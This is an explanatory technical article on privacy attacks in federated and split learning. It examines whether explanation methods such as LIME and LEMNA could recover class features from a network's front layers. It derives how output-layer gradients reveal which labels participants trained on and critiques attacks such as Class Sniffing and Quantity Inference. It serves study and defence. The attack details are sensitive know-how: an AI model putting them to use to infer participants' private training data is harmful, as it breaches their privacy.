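# Recovering the features of each class from the front layers of a neural network with LIME and LEMNA

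## What is visible, what is hidden and what an explanation needs

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a program file, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes the answer in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Explanation methods estimate which parts of the input led to the answer. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies what one participant in a shared training scheme can learn about the other participants' data, using attacks that read the network's last layer. For an observer who can see only the first few layers, the paper briefly suggests using two explanation methods, LIME (2016) and LEMNA (2018), to find the key features of each class, but it does not test the idea. Whether the idea could work depends on who can see which layers and what information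 the two methods need.

### A classifier in two parts

Write x for the input and cut the network at some layer. The layers on the input side of the cut, the front layers, form a function φ. The layers after it, the head, form a function h. The whole classifier is then

f(x) = h(φ(x)).

Each layer has weights, numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. A plain fully connected layer outputs σ(aW + b), where a is the vector from the previous layer, W is the layer's weights, b is a constant vector and σ is a simple non-linear function. The entries of that output are activations, one per unit, and they vary with the input. The last layer of the head has one unit for each class, whose value is the class score.

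For example, one of the networks that Wang and colleagues used classifies images of handwritten digits. It has a hidden layer of 256 units, a second of 64, and ten outputs. Splitting it after the second hidden layer gives a φ that turns an image into 64 numbers and an h that turns those numbers into ten scores. None of the 64 numbers corresponds to the digit seven in the way that one of the ten scores does.

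Training computes a loss L that measures how far the scores are from the correct label, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. The change in the weights after a round of training is called the update. Training calculates these steps backwards from the last layer to the first, so the update of the front layers depends on the head and the labels, even when both are hidden from an observer.

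The word "feature" has two meanings in this field, and the proposal needs both. A feature of an input is an identifiable part of it, such as a patch of an image, a word, a byte in a program file or a column in a table. A feature of a hidden unit is whatever pattern raises that unit's activation, and it may have no name. When Wang and colleagues write that front layers extract features, they mean patterns inside the network. LIME and LEMNA report on parts of the input, so connecting their results to those patterns takes extra work.

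### Who sees only the front layers

In federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for a scheme in which phones keep their data and a server aggregates the updates they compute. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) describe the usual round in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. The server selects some clients, each trains the current model on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results into a new global model and sends it to all clients. Wang and colleagues mostly simulated 100 clients, selecting ten per round.

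Every client in this scheme receives the complete model, including the head. Wang and colleagues rely on this and describe federated learning problems as "always in the white-box form", meaning that the attacker can read all the parameters. The setting they attack therefore doesn't include an observer who sees only the front layers, but other arrangements do.

Vertical federated learning is the clearest case. Here the parties hold different facts about the same people. In the example of Ye, Jiang and colleagues, in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, an online retailer has browsing histories and orders, a social network company has profiles of many of the same users, and the retailer wants a better recommendation model. The retailer is the "active party" and holds the labels and the upper part of the network. The social network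 company is the "passive party" and holds bottom layers for its own columns of data. For each record the passive party computes its activations and sends them over. The active party combines them with its own, completes the calculation, compares the result with the label, and returns the gradient: how the loss would change if each of those activations changed. The passive party uses this to update its bottom layers. With N parties that each run layers of their own the classifier is

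f(x) = h(φ₁(x₁), …, φ_N(x_N)),

and passive party i holds φᵢ and nothing more. How much of the network that is varies. In the design of Ye and colleagues it is only a slice of the first layer, a single matrix product, while Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give each passive party a feature extractor of its own.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that a passive party may not know the task. For example, an insurer that uses data from a maker of wearables has no duty to tell the maker how many classes the model has or what they mean. The backdoor attacks that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, in which one party tries to plant a hidden trigger in the model, all assumed some knowledge of this kind, and they judge none of the attacks feasible without it. Anyone who wants the key features of "each class" has the same problem,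 because they first need a list of classes.

Bottom layers also appear to carry less information about the labels than the layers above them. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) measured the mutual information between layer outputs and labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was much higher in the top model, and the bottom model's share fell as more passive parties joined. *LEA* (2026) assumes an adversary that has its own bottom model but no access to the top model's parameters.

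Split learning cuts a network between a client with private data and a server with computing power. In the basic form, which *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) sets out, the client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest and holds the labels. The client is then a front-layer observer. A U-shaped form exists for cases where the labels are private as well: the client keeps both ends of the network and the server runs only the middle. That client has the class scores and needs no help. (Readers of *LightSplit* (2026) should know that it uses "head" for the client's first layers and "tail" for its last.)

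Ordinary federated learning can also hide the output layer. Mazzone and colleagues built a system that keeps chosen layers under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it. Encrypting only the output layer leaves the front layers readable throughout training. Decryption needs every party's share of the key, so no participant alone can read a class score.

Private heads, where all clients share φ but each keeps its own head to itself, would have a similar effect. The scheme in *Let's Focus* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2024) is close to this. A server trains the feature extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients train only the classification layers. But the server then collects and averages those layers, so the head is not private. If the clients kept them back, the server would have φ but no head, and each client could get class scores only from its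 own head.

The remaining case is a finished model on a phone or a small device. A user can extract one by reverse engineering or by copying the device's memory, according to *SoK*, a survey of the security of such models by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026). The usual hardware remedy is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose code and data the user cannot read. Running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, *No Privacy Left Outside*, 2023), so some designers shield only the layers nearest the output. Very small devices have no room for more, because their secure memory is only tens of kilobytes (*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, 2026). Partial shielding may become rarer on large machines, because newer processors from Nvidia and Arm are beginning to run entire large models in secure mode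 (*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, 2026), which would hide the front layers as well.

### Weights, activations, updates and the final answer

"Access to the front layers" can mean access to their weights, activations or updates. Someone with the weights of φ can compute φ(x) for any input, including made-up ones. Someone with only the activations, such as the server in split learning, receives φ(x) for the clients' data but cannot compute φ for the slightly altered copies of x that LIME and LEMNA use. Updates show how the weights change over time, and anyone who keeps two successive copies of the weights can get them by subtraction.

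Passive parties and split-learning clients also receive gradients. With z = φ(x), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂s,

where s is the vector of class scores and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to z. Both factors come from the hidden side: J from the head, and ∂L/∂s from the scores and the true label. Something about the labels therefore gets through, and Ye and colleagues list several attacks that recover labels from it. The signal is not steady. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients separate the classes only early in training, and that the bottom model's activations do so only once it has learned something useful.

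Whether the observer can also ask the whole model for an answer is a separate matter, and it cuts across all of this.

| Arrangement and observer | Weights of φ | Activations | Updates | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical federated learning, passive party | Its own bottom layers | For its own columns | Yes, and gradients | No |
| Basic split learning, client | Yes | For any input | Yes, and gradients | Only if the server returns it |
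| Federated learning with encrypted output layer, one participant | Yes | For any input | Yes, for readable layers | Encrypted |
| Federated learning with private heads, server | Yes | For inputs it has | Yes | No |
| Device with shielded last layers, user | Yes | For any input | No, training is over | Yes, usually a bare label |

The last entry is based on a survey by Zhang and colleagues of the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common tasks. All 24 apps returned only the predicted label, not the model's confidence.

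### The proposal and its obstacle

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues explain why their attacks use the output layer rather than the front layers. The attacks infer which labels clients trained on, and in what quantity, from changes in the weights that feed each output unit. Each class has its own output unit, but in the front layers a class has many features, and different classes can share them, as cats and dogs share fur. Some of these features may also mean nothing to a human analyst, especially in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

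They suggest that an attacker who cannot reach the output layer might use explainable machine learning "to extract the key features of each class", and they name LIME "for linear classifiers" and LEMNA "for deep neural networks". The key features could then serve as identifiers for the labels, and they say their own method is "possibly able to build on them".

The description of LIME contains an important error. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, present LIME as a method for any classifier. The linear model is the surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier that LIME fits near one input. LEMNA takes the same approach. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes LEMNA's core idea as approximating a small area of the decision boundary with a simple interpretable model. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed LEMNA for security work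 and tested it on a malware classifier and on a detector of where functions start in binary code.

The proposal also leaves out some steps. Even if an explanation shows that whiskers mark the class "cat", the attacker must still find the units in the front layers that respond to whiskers. To learn whether anyone trained on cats in a given round, the attacker must then see a change in those units' weights that other classes would not have caused. Wang and colleagues hold that the weights corresponding to a feature change when the feature is present in the training data but not when it is absent, which is a reason to hope for such a change. But their remark about fur suggests that the change may not be specific to one class, since training on cats or on dogs could equally well alter the weights of a unit that responds to fur.

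To explain why a classifier chose class c, LIME and LEMNA make many altered copies x′ of the input, record the classifier's output for c on each, and fit a surrogate to those pairs. An observer of the front layers has φ(x′) instead of this output. Fitting a surrogate to a single activation would show which parts of the input drive that hidden unit, but not how the unit relates to class c, because that depends on h.

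An observer cannot work out the link between features and classes from φ alone. In a network that tells cats from dogs, swapping the head's two outputs leaves the front layers unchanged but turns every explanation for "cat" into an explanation for "dog". Observing the training of φ does not reveal the link either. Under the usual loss functions, swapping the two labels throughout the data, and the head's starting weights to match, leaves the updates to φ exactly the same. The link has to come from outside the front layers, whether from labelled examples, gradients or the full model's outputs.

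The phone user in the table does get such answers, though only as bare labels. But LIME and LEMNA treat the classifier as a closed box, so a user who can query the whole model can run them without looking at the front layers. Neither method will run without modification for the observer Wang and colleagues had in mind, who has only a few front layers.

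## How the output layer reveals which labels were trained on

When a network learns from an example of some class, the weights into that class's output unit go up and the weights into the other output units go down. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments and based three attacks on it. The pattern also follows from the standard loss function for classifiers, and the derivation shows why the attacks need the output layer.

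### The gradient for each class

Let a be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and let w_c be the weights that lead from it into the output unit for class c. The class score is s_c = w_c·a + b_c, where b_c is a constant called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the correct class is t, this comes to

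L = −s_t + log Σ_j exp(s_j).

Now differentiate with respect to s_c. The second term gives p_c. The first gives −1 if c is the correct class and nothing otherwise. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest,

∂L/∂s_c = p_c − y_c.

The weights w_c affect the loss only through s_c, so the chain rule multiplies this by a:

∂L/∂w_c = (p_c − y_c)·a.

Training moves weights against the gradient, so one step with learning rate η adds η(y_c − p_c)·a to w_c. Probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so y_c − p_c is positive for the correct class and negative for every other class. The direction in which each weight changes also depends on the sign of the corresponding entry in a. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so no entry of a is negative. In these networks, a step never lowers the weights into the correct class or raises the weights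 into any other class.

For example, take a = (1, 2) and p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), with class 1 correct and η = 0.1.

| Class | y − p | Change in incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +0.8 | (+0.08, +0.16) |
| 2 | −0.5 | (−0.05, −0.10) |
| 3 | −0.3 | (−0.03, −0.06) |

Each column of changes adds up to zero because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. Class 2 has the largest decrease because the network wrongly gave it the highest probability.

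Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used the signs in a single training example's gradient to identify its label. In 1,000 runs on each of three image collections, one with 5,749 classes, the method identified every label correctly. It can also handle negative activations, because the gradient for the correct class still points in the opposite direction from all the others, even if the individual signs no longer indicate the label. But the method needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas a federated update combines many examples from many clients.

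### Three attacks by a participant

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker is an ordinary participant who subtracts one round's global model from the next to get the combined update of the selected clients. The attack does not need individual updates, so it also works under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that many schemes use to let the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. If the server selects the attacker in that round, the attacker subtracts its own contribution.

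The attacker needs a good deal of prior knowledge. It must have auxiliary data for the labels it wants to infer, about as much as a typical participant has. It must also know roughly how many clients the server selects, how many labels each client holds and how many examples each label has. Wang and colleagues suggest collecting data from a few participants to estimate these numbers. They also assume that clients with the same label change the weights in similar ways.

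To calibrate, the attacker trains a copy of the current global model on examples of only one class, records how much the weights into each output unit change, and repeats this from the same starting point for every other class. Averaging these changes gives w_p, the typical rise in a class's weights when the model trains on that class, and w_n, the typical fall when it trains on another. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the averages were about +3.00 and −0.25. These fit the derivation only roughly, since under cross-entropy a rise of 3.00 would go with an average fall of 0.33 across the nine other digits. The paper gives mean squared error and mean absolute error as examples of loss functions.

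Class Sniffing detects whether a label appeared in a training round. If no selected client holds the label, its weights only decrease, by an amount the attacker can calculate. A drop close to that amount means the label was absent, while a much smaller drop or a rise means at least one client trained on it.

**Quantity Inference** estimates how many clients hold the label. Suppose the server selects m clients with N_L labels each, and x of them hold the label in question. Together they make m·N_L contributions to the label's weights, of which x are rises and the rest falls. The global model moves by the average over clients, G, so

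x·w_p + (m·N_L − x)·w_n = m·G,

which gives

x = m(G − N_L·w_n) / (w_p − w_n).

(The first of these equations has a misprint in the paper, with w_p where the second term needs w_n. As printed, x cancels out. The paper's formula for x is correct.)

With the MNIST averages, ten clients and four labels per client, a change of G = 0.3 gives x = 10 × (0.3 + 1) / 3.25 = 4. The other cases look like this:

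| Clients holding the label | Total of all contributions | Change in the global model, G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −6.75 | −0.675 |
| 2 | −3.50 | −0.350 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| 4 | +3.00 | +0.300 |
| 5 | +6.25 | +0.625 |

When three of the ten clients trained on the label, the weights still go down slightly. Wang and colleagues call this the "offset" phenomenon. An attacker who looked only for a rise would miss the label, so Class Sniffing compares the change with the floor of −1.00 instead of zero. The formula for x also allows for the falls, and N_L does not need to be very exact, because an error of one whole label shifts the answer by about 0.8 of a client.

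Individual weights don't follow the averages exactly, so the attacker discards those whose typical fall is more than half their typical rise, then applies the formula separately to each remaining weight into the output unit. It also drops any weight that implies fewer than zero owners or more than m, and averages the remaining estimates. If these disagree too much, the attacker abandons the round, which happened less than 1% of the time in normal conditions.

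**Whole Determination** covers the whole training history instead of a single round. Once a model is reasonably accurate, the ratio of |w_p| to |w_n| is larger for rare labels than for common ones. The attacker calculates this ratio for every label and uses a clustering algorithm to group the labels by frequency. This requires only the current model and the auxiliary data, not a record of past updates. Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the features of different classes as independent, but the gradient may explain it more simply. A network already gives a common class high probability on its own examples, so there is little to correct and |w_p| stays small. It also tends to give that class too much probability on other examples, which makes |w_n| larger.

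### The success rates against plain guessing

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each with three to five randomly chosen main labels and a few examples of other labels. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), and two datasets with seven labels each, Fer2013 (facial expressions) and HAM10000 (skin lesions). Over 100 rounds with ten clients per round, Class Sniffing succeeded 92–99% of the time, depending on the label and the network. Quantity Inference came within one client of the true number 91–100% of the time.

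The paper does not compare these rates with guessing. A rough estimate can assume that clients draw their labels independently and ignore the few extra examples. Each client then has about a 40% chance of holding any given one of the ten labels. The chance that all ten clients lack it is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so someone who always answered "present" would be right about 99% of the time without looking at the model. The extra examples make absence even rarer. Class Sniffing did no better than this guess. The test also had too few absences to show how often the attack reports a label that isn't there, which is what an attacker looking for a rare disease would most want to know.

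Quantity Inference does better, clearly beating a fixed guess in both settings. Under the same assumption, always answering "four" would be within one client of the truth about 67% of the time. For the seven-label collections, the best fixed guess is six, which scores about 66%.

The method's lead over guessing grows with the number of clients selected, although its success rate falls. When the server selected 50 of the 100 participants instead of ten, success on MNIST dropped from 99% to 88%, but the best fixed guess would be right only about 33% of the time. Changes in how the clients trained also lowered the success rate, to as low as 82% with very small training batches and 87% when clients made many passes over their data before reporting back.

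Whole Determination scored 90–100% over 20 training runs for each network. A run counted as a success only if every label ended up in the right group. Ten labels can form three groups in 9,330 ways, so luck doesn't explain these scores. The amounts of training data are puzzling, though. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio separates two labels clearly when one has four times as many examples as the other, but they gave the labels in their three groups Q, Q/4 and Q/5 examples, and Q/4 is only 1.25 times Q/5. It would be good to see this experiment repeated.

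Wang and colleagues tested compression as a defence, with clients uploading only their larger weight changes. When clients sent half of the changes to the weights leading into the output layer, Quantity Inference still succeeded 95% of the time, against 96% without compression, but the attacker abandoned 37% of rounds, up from none. The 95% can only refer to the rounds that were not abandoned, so the attack produced a correct count in about 60% of all rounds, which is below the 67% for guessing. An attacker who guessed "four" in the abandoned rounds could reach roughly 85% overall. In *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022) judged gradient compression a practical way to reduce label leakage. Wang and colleagues' results fit that judgement better than the nearly unchanged success rate alone suggests.

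Both MNIST networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it gave no obvious protection. Wang and colleagues also say their attacks work under differential privacy, where clients or the server add random noise to the updates, but they did not include it in their defence experiments.

### Later attacks on the output layer

In most later work, the attacker is at the server rather than a client and tries to recover the labels of one particular client. *iDLG* could handle only one example at a time. *See through Gradients* (2021) extended the sign rule to a batch of images, provided no two share a label. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) removed that condition and estimated the number of examples per label from the last layer's gradients. Wainakh and colleagues used the size of the gradients as well as their direction. All of these attacks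 use the gradients of the last layer's weights. Some later ones use the gradient of the bias instead, which is exactly p_c − y_c, not multiplied by any activations. The weight gradients still work if the output layer has no bias, as *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) points out.

The closest relative of the 2019 counting formula is in Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*. Let S_{n,j} be the average probability that the network gives to class j when the example really belongs to class n. For a batch of B examples, N_j of them from class j, they show that the expected change in that class's bias after one step is

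(η/B) · (N_j Σ_{n≠j} S_{j,n} − Σ_{n≠j} N_n S_{n,j}).

This is the same balance of rises and falls. But Wang and colleagues use one average fall for all the other classes, while Chen and Vikalo use a separate term for each pair of classes and solve for all the counts together. That should help when some classes resemble each other, since a network confuses cats with dogs more often than with lorries. Chen and Vikalo estimate the S terms by running the current model on auxiliary data. When they used only five examples per class instead of 100, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

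Their method recovered at least 99.6% of the labels when the model was untrained and its clients trained for one pass, and still recovered more than 90% when they trained for ten. All the methods they tested got worse as the model improved, and theirs recovered about 80% of the labels once the model was 80% accurate. This also follows from the derivation, because when p is nearly equal to y, the gradient is close to zero and small errors in the estimates outweigh it.

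Chen and Vikalo's attack requires the server to see each client's own update. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, write that secure aggregation leaves passive attacks of this kind "completely invalidated". This is consistent with the 2019 results, which describe the selected clients as a group and can't tie a label to any one of them. To tie labels to individual clients, the 2024 attack needs a dishonest server that sends each client a slightly different model. The server alters one layer so that the inputs and outputs of the final layer no longer depend on the client's data. Because the server knows these values in advance, it can split the summed gradients into one part per client by solving a set of linear equations. Wang, Chang and colleagues report 100% accuracy.

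Recent attacks rely more on simulation. *Whispers of Data* (2025) estimates the size of the target's dataset, simulates virtual clients and trains a model to infer label proportions from how well each label generalises over successive rounds. The virtual clients include varying amounts of noise so that the attack can cope with differential privacy. *Fed-Listing* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. The server simulates the federated training many times on auxiliary data, collects last-layer gradients from clients whose label mix it knows, and trains an attack model on them. *EC-LDA* (2025), which also targets graph networks, lets the server tamper with the model's parameters.

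The newer attacks are more precise than the 2019 ones and give results for individual clients, but they usually assume an attacker with more access. A participant who sees only the combined update is a weaker but perhaps more realistic attacker. *Fed-Listing* still uses the last layer, so it doesn't directly help someone who sees only the front layers.

### Why the reading fails further forward

The gradient for w_c contains the error of one class only, p_c − y_c. One layer further forward this is no longer true. The error that reaches the last hidden layer is

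∂L/∂a = Σ_c (p_c − y_c)·w_c,

a sum over all classes, weighted by the hidden weights of the head.

A network has the classes cat, dog and lorry, and a hidden unit that responds to fur. The unit's weights into the three outputs are 2, 2 and −1, and the network's probabilities for some image are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the label is "cat", the error at the fur unit is −0.8×2 + 0.5×2 + 0.3×(−1) = −0.9. If the label is "dog", the error is 0.2×2 − 0.5×2 + 0.3×(−1) = −0.9, so training pushes the unit in the same direction by the same amount for both labels. The label "lorry" gives +2.1. This is the shared-fur problem that Wang and colleagues describe, and the match is exact here because the unit has equal weights into cat and dog.

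Each earlier layer mixes the errors again through its own weights, and ReLU blocks the error wherever a unit was inactive. A convolutional layer also applies the same weights at every position in the image, so their update sums the contributions from all positions. No unit in the front layers corresponds to a single label, so the attacker has no obvious place to measure w_p and w_n.

*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) confirms this for the layer just before the output, where the signs and values of the activation gradients do not directly reveal the label. Inferring labels seems to get harder quickly with distance from the output. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* found that moving the cut one layer towards the input weakened label inference considerably, and that moving it three layers made the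 attacks no better than random guessing.

The mixture still contains information about the labels, and someone who knows the head's weights can partly undo it. Zhang and Chow (2024) did this in *GDBR* from a layer in front of the output, but in a fully connected network their results were worse for layers nearer the input. Their method estimates a layer's typical activations from auxiliary data, which they found harder near the input because the features there are more primitive and vary more between examples.

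## What the early layers of a convolutional network encode

An observer who holds the weights of φ can feed in images and record how each hidden unit responds. These responses may reveal more about the classes than the updates do. The proposal works only if a person can name what the units respond to, the activations contain information about the class, and the classifier uses that information. A layer may meet some of these conditions better than others. Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, whose front layers Wang and colleagues considered especially hard to interpret.

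### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. For a 5×5 filter w with bias b, the activation at position (i, j) is

a_ij = max(0, b + Σ_u Σ_v w_uv · x_(i+u, j+v)), with u and v running from 0 to 4.

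The resulting grid of activations is a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and produces one map per filter. Each filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect its activation. Suppose the units in one layer have fields r pixels wide, and the fields of neighbouring units start j pixels apart. A filter or pooling block that spans k of these units then has a field of width

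r + (k − 1)·j.

If it moves in steps of s units, neighbouring fields in the new layer start s·j pixels apart.

The convolutional network that Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST applies ten 5×5 filters and 2×2 pooling, then twenty 5×5 filters and 2×2 pooling again. They give the image size as 32×32, but the layer after that takes 320 values (20 maps of 4×4), which fits the usual 28×28 images, while 32×32 images would give 500.

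| Layer | Size of each map | Receptive field | Pixels, out of 784 | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 24×24 | 5×5 | 25 | 3% |
| First pooling | 12×12 | 6×6 | 36 | 5% |
| Second convolution | 8×8 | 14×14 | 196 | 25% |
| Second pooling | 4×4 | 16×16 | 256 | 33% |

In an image of a handwritten digit, a 5×5 patch can hold part of a pen stroke, which could belong to almost any digit. A 14×14 patch can hold a whole loop, but the loop could belong to a 0, 6, 8 or 9. Early receptive fields cover a far smaller share of a photograph. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes images of 224×224 pixels and has 7×7 filters in its first layer, so each first-layer unit depends on about a thousandth of the image. That layer has only 96 filters for 1,000 classes, so the classes have to share them.

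None of this applies to the fully connected network that Wang and colleagues also trained on MNIST. Each of the 256 units in its first hidden layer has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels, so a single unit could in principle respond to the shape of a whole digit.

### Which features a person can name

Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to turn an activation back into a picture. They trained their eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse until they reached the pixels. Pooling has no exact reverse because it discards all but the largest value in each block, so they recorded where each largest value came from and put it back there. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map over images that the network had not trained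 on.

Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards. It is not always obvious from the image patches alone what a unit responds to. The nine patches for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

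The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. If federated training behaves the same way, an observer watching the front layers for signs of particular features would have to start early.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes the subjective interpretation of such pictures as a major limitation, since it usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019), in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, add that no theoretical criterion connects the reconstructed patterns to the network's prediction. As one check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image, and the activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction.

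Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual inspection with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,376 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. In their terms a "unit" is a filter together with its whole feature map. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, then marked the regions M of every image where it exceeds that level. They compared M with the regions L that people had labelled with a concept, and computed

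IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

the shared area divided by the combined area over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their area. It is also uneven, because M covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so a unit cannot count as a detector of a colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels, even if it responds only to that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

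"Network Dissection" examines two copies of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts emerged in the fifth. For each unit in the places network, human raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. A unit counts as nameable here if raters accepted a description that another person had written for it earlier.

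| Layer | Nameable units | Human description accepted by a second group of raters | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People could therefore name more than half of the units in the first layer, so the claim that front-layer features mean nothing to a human analyst is too strong for this network. The automatic labels did worst in that layer because the collection had few concepts that suited such simple patterns. Some early units lack names, but the bigger problem is that a name like "red" or "striped" fits objects from many classes.

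Some units also respond to more than one kind of object. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responded to both horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They treat these as generalisations, and "four-legged animal" would be a fair name for the first. But an observer could not determine from either unit which of the two things had been in the training data. The published counts omit such cases because each unit gets only its top-ranked label.

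### How much class information the layers contain

A layer can separate the classes perfectly well without a single nameable unit. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the places network. They multiplied the vector of activations by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet the rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q:

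h(z) = h(QᵀQz).

The fall also means that the original units were special, because a random rotation would have left the number of nameable concepts about the same if they had been spread evenly over all directions in activation space. Bau and colleagues likewise conclude in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect from an arbitrary choice of axes. They ran the rotation test on a late layer, though, and early layers may behave differently.

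Training choices also affect how many units can be named. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activations at each layer to speed up training, considerably reduced the number of nameable units, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of the representation. Front layers could therefore work normally but contain few nameable units.

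Researchers usually measure class information with a probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's activations. Zeiler and Fergus kept different numbers of layers from their ImageNet network and trained a linear classifier on top of each shortened network. They tested these classifiers on two smaller collections of object photographs, using 30 training images per class for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256.

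| Layers kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

A linear classifier trained on the first layer alone does much better than guessing, which would score about 0.4% on 256 classes. It also comes close to the 46.5% that Zeiler and Fergus got on Caltech-101 when they trained the entire network from scratch on the same few images, and with the second layer it scores well above that. So the front layers contain a good deal of class information, which a linear classifier can partly recover, although no single early unit stands for a class.

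That doesn't mean the information comes from training. φ works only from the image, so its activations cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do, and a probe measures how easy that information is to read. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports a result from Alain and Bengio, who proposed linear probes in 2016. They found that the features of a convolutional network with random, untrained weights gave a test error of only 2% on MNIST, and that the best features came straight after the first layer. The fully trained MNIST networks of Wang and colleagues have the same accuracy, 98%.

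On an easy task like this, a successful probe reveals almost nothing about what φ has learned. To show that the front layers had learned something about a class, an attacker or auditor would need to compare them with untrained layers of the same design, and would need labelled images to train the probe.

### Strong features that the classifier may not use

Information in the activations matters to a prediction only if the head uses it. Zeiler and Fergus tested this with the same grey square, this time recording the probability of the correct class as well as the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, both dropped when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was covered but a ball in the picture was still visible, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded most to the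 text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest feature map responded most to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

Although there are only three pictures, they are enough to show that an observer who has only φ cannot assume that the most active units are the key features of the class.

Simple features can matter a great deal to a classifier. Buhrmester and colleagues reproduce a test image that combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network classified this image as an elephant, which they cite as evidence that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. Texture detectors appear in the early layers, so on some tasks these layers may contain much of the information that determines the classification.

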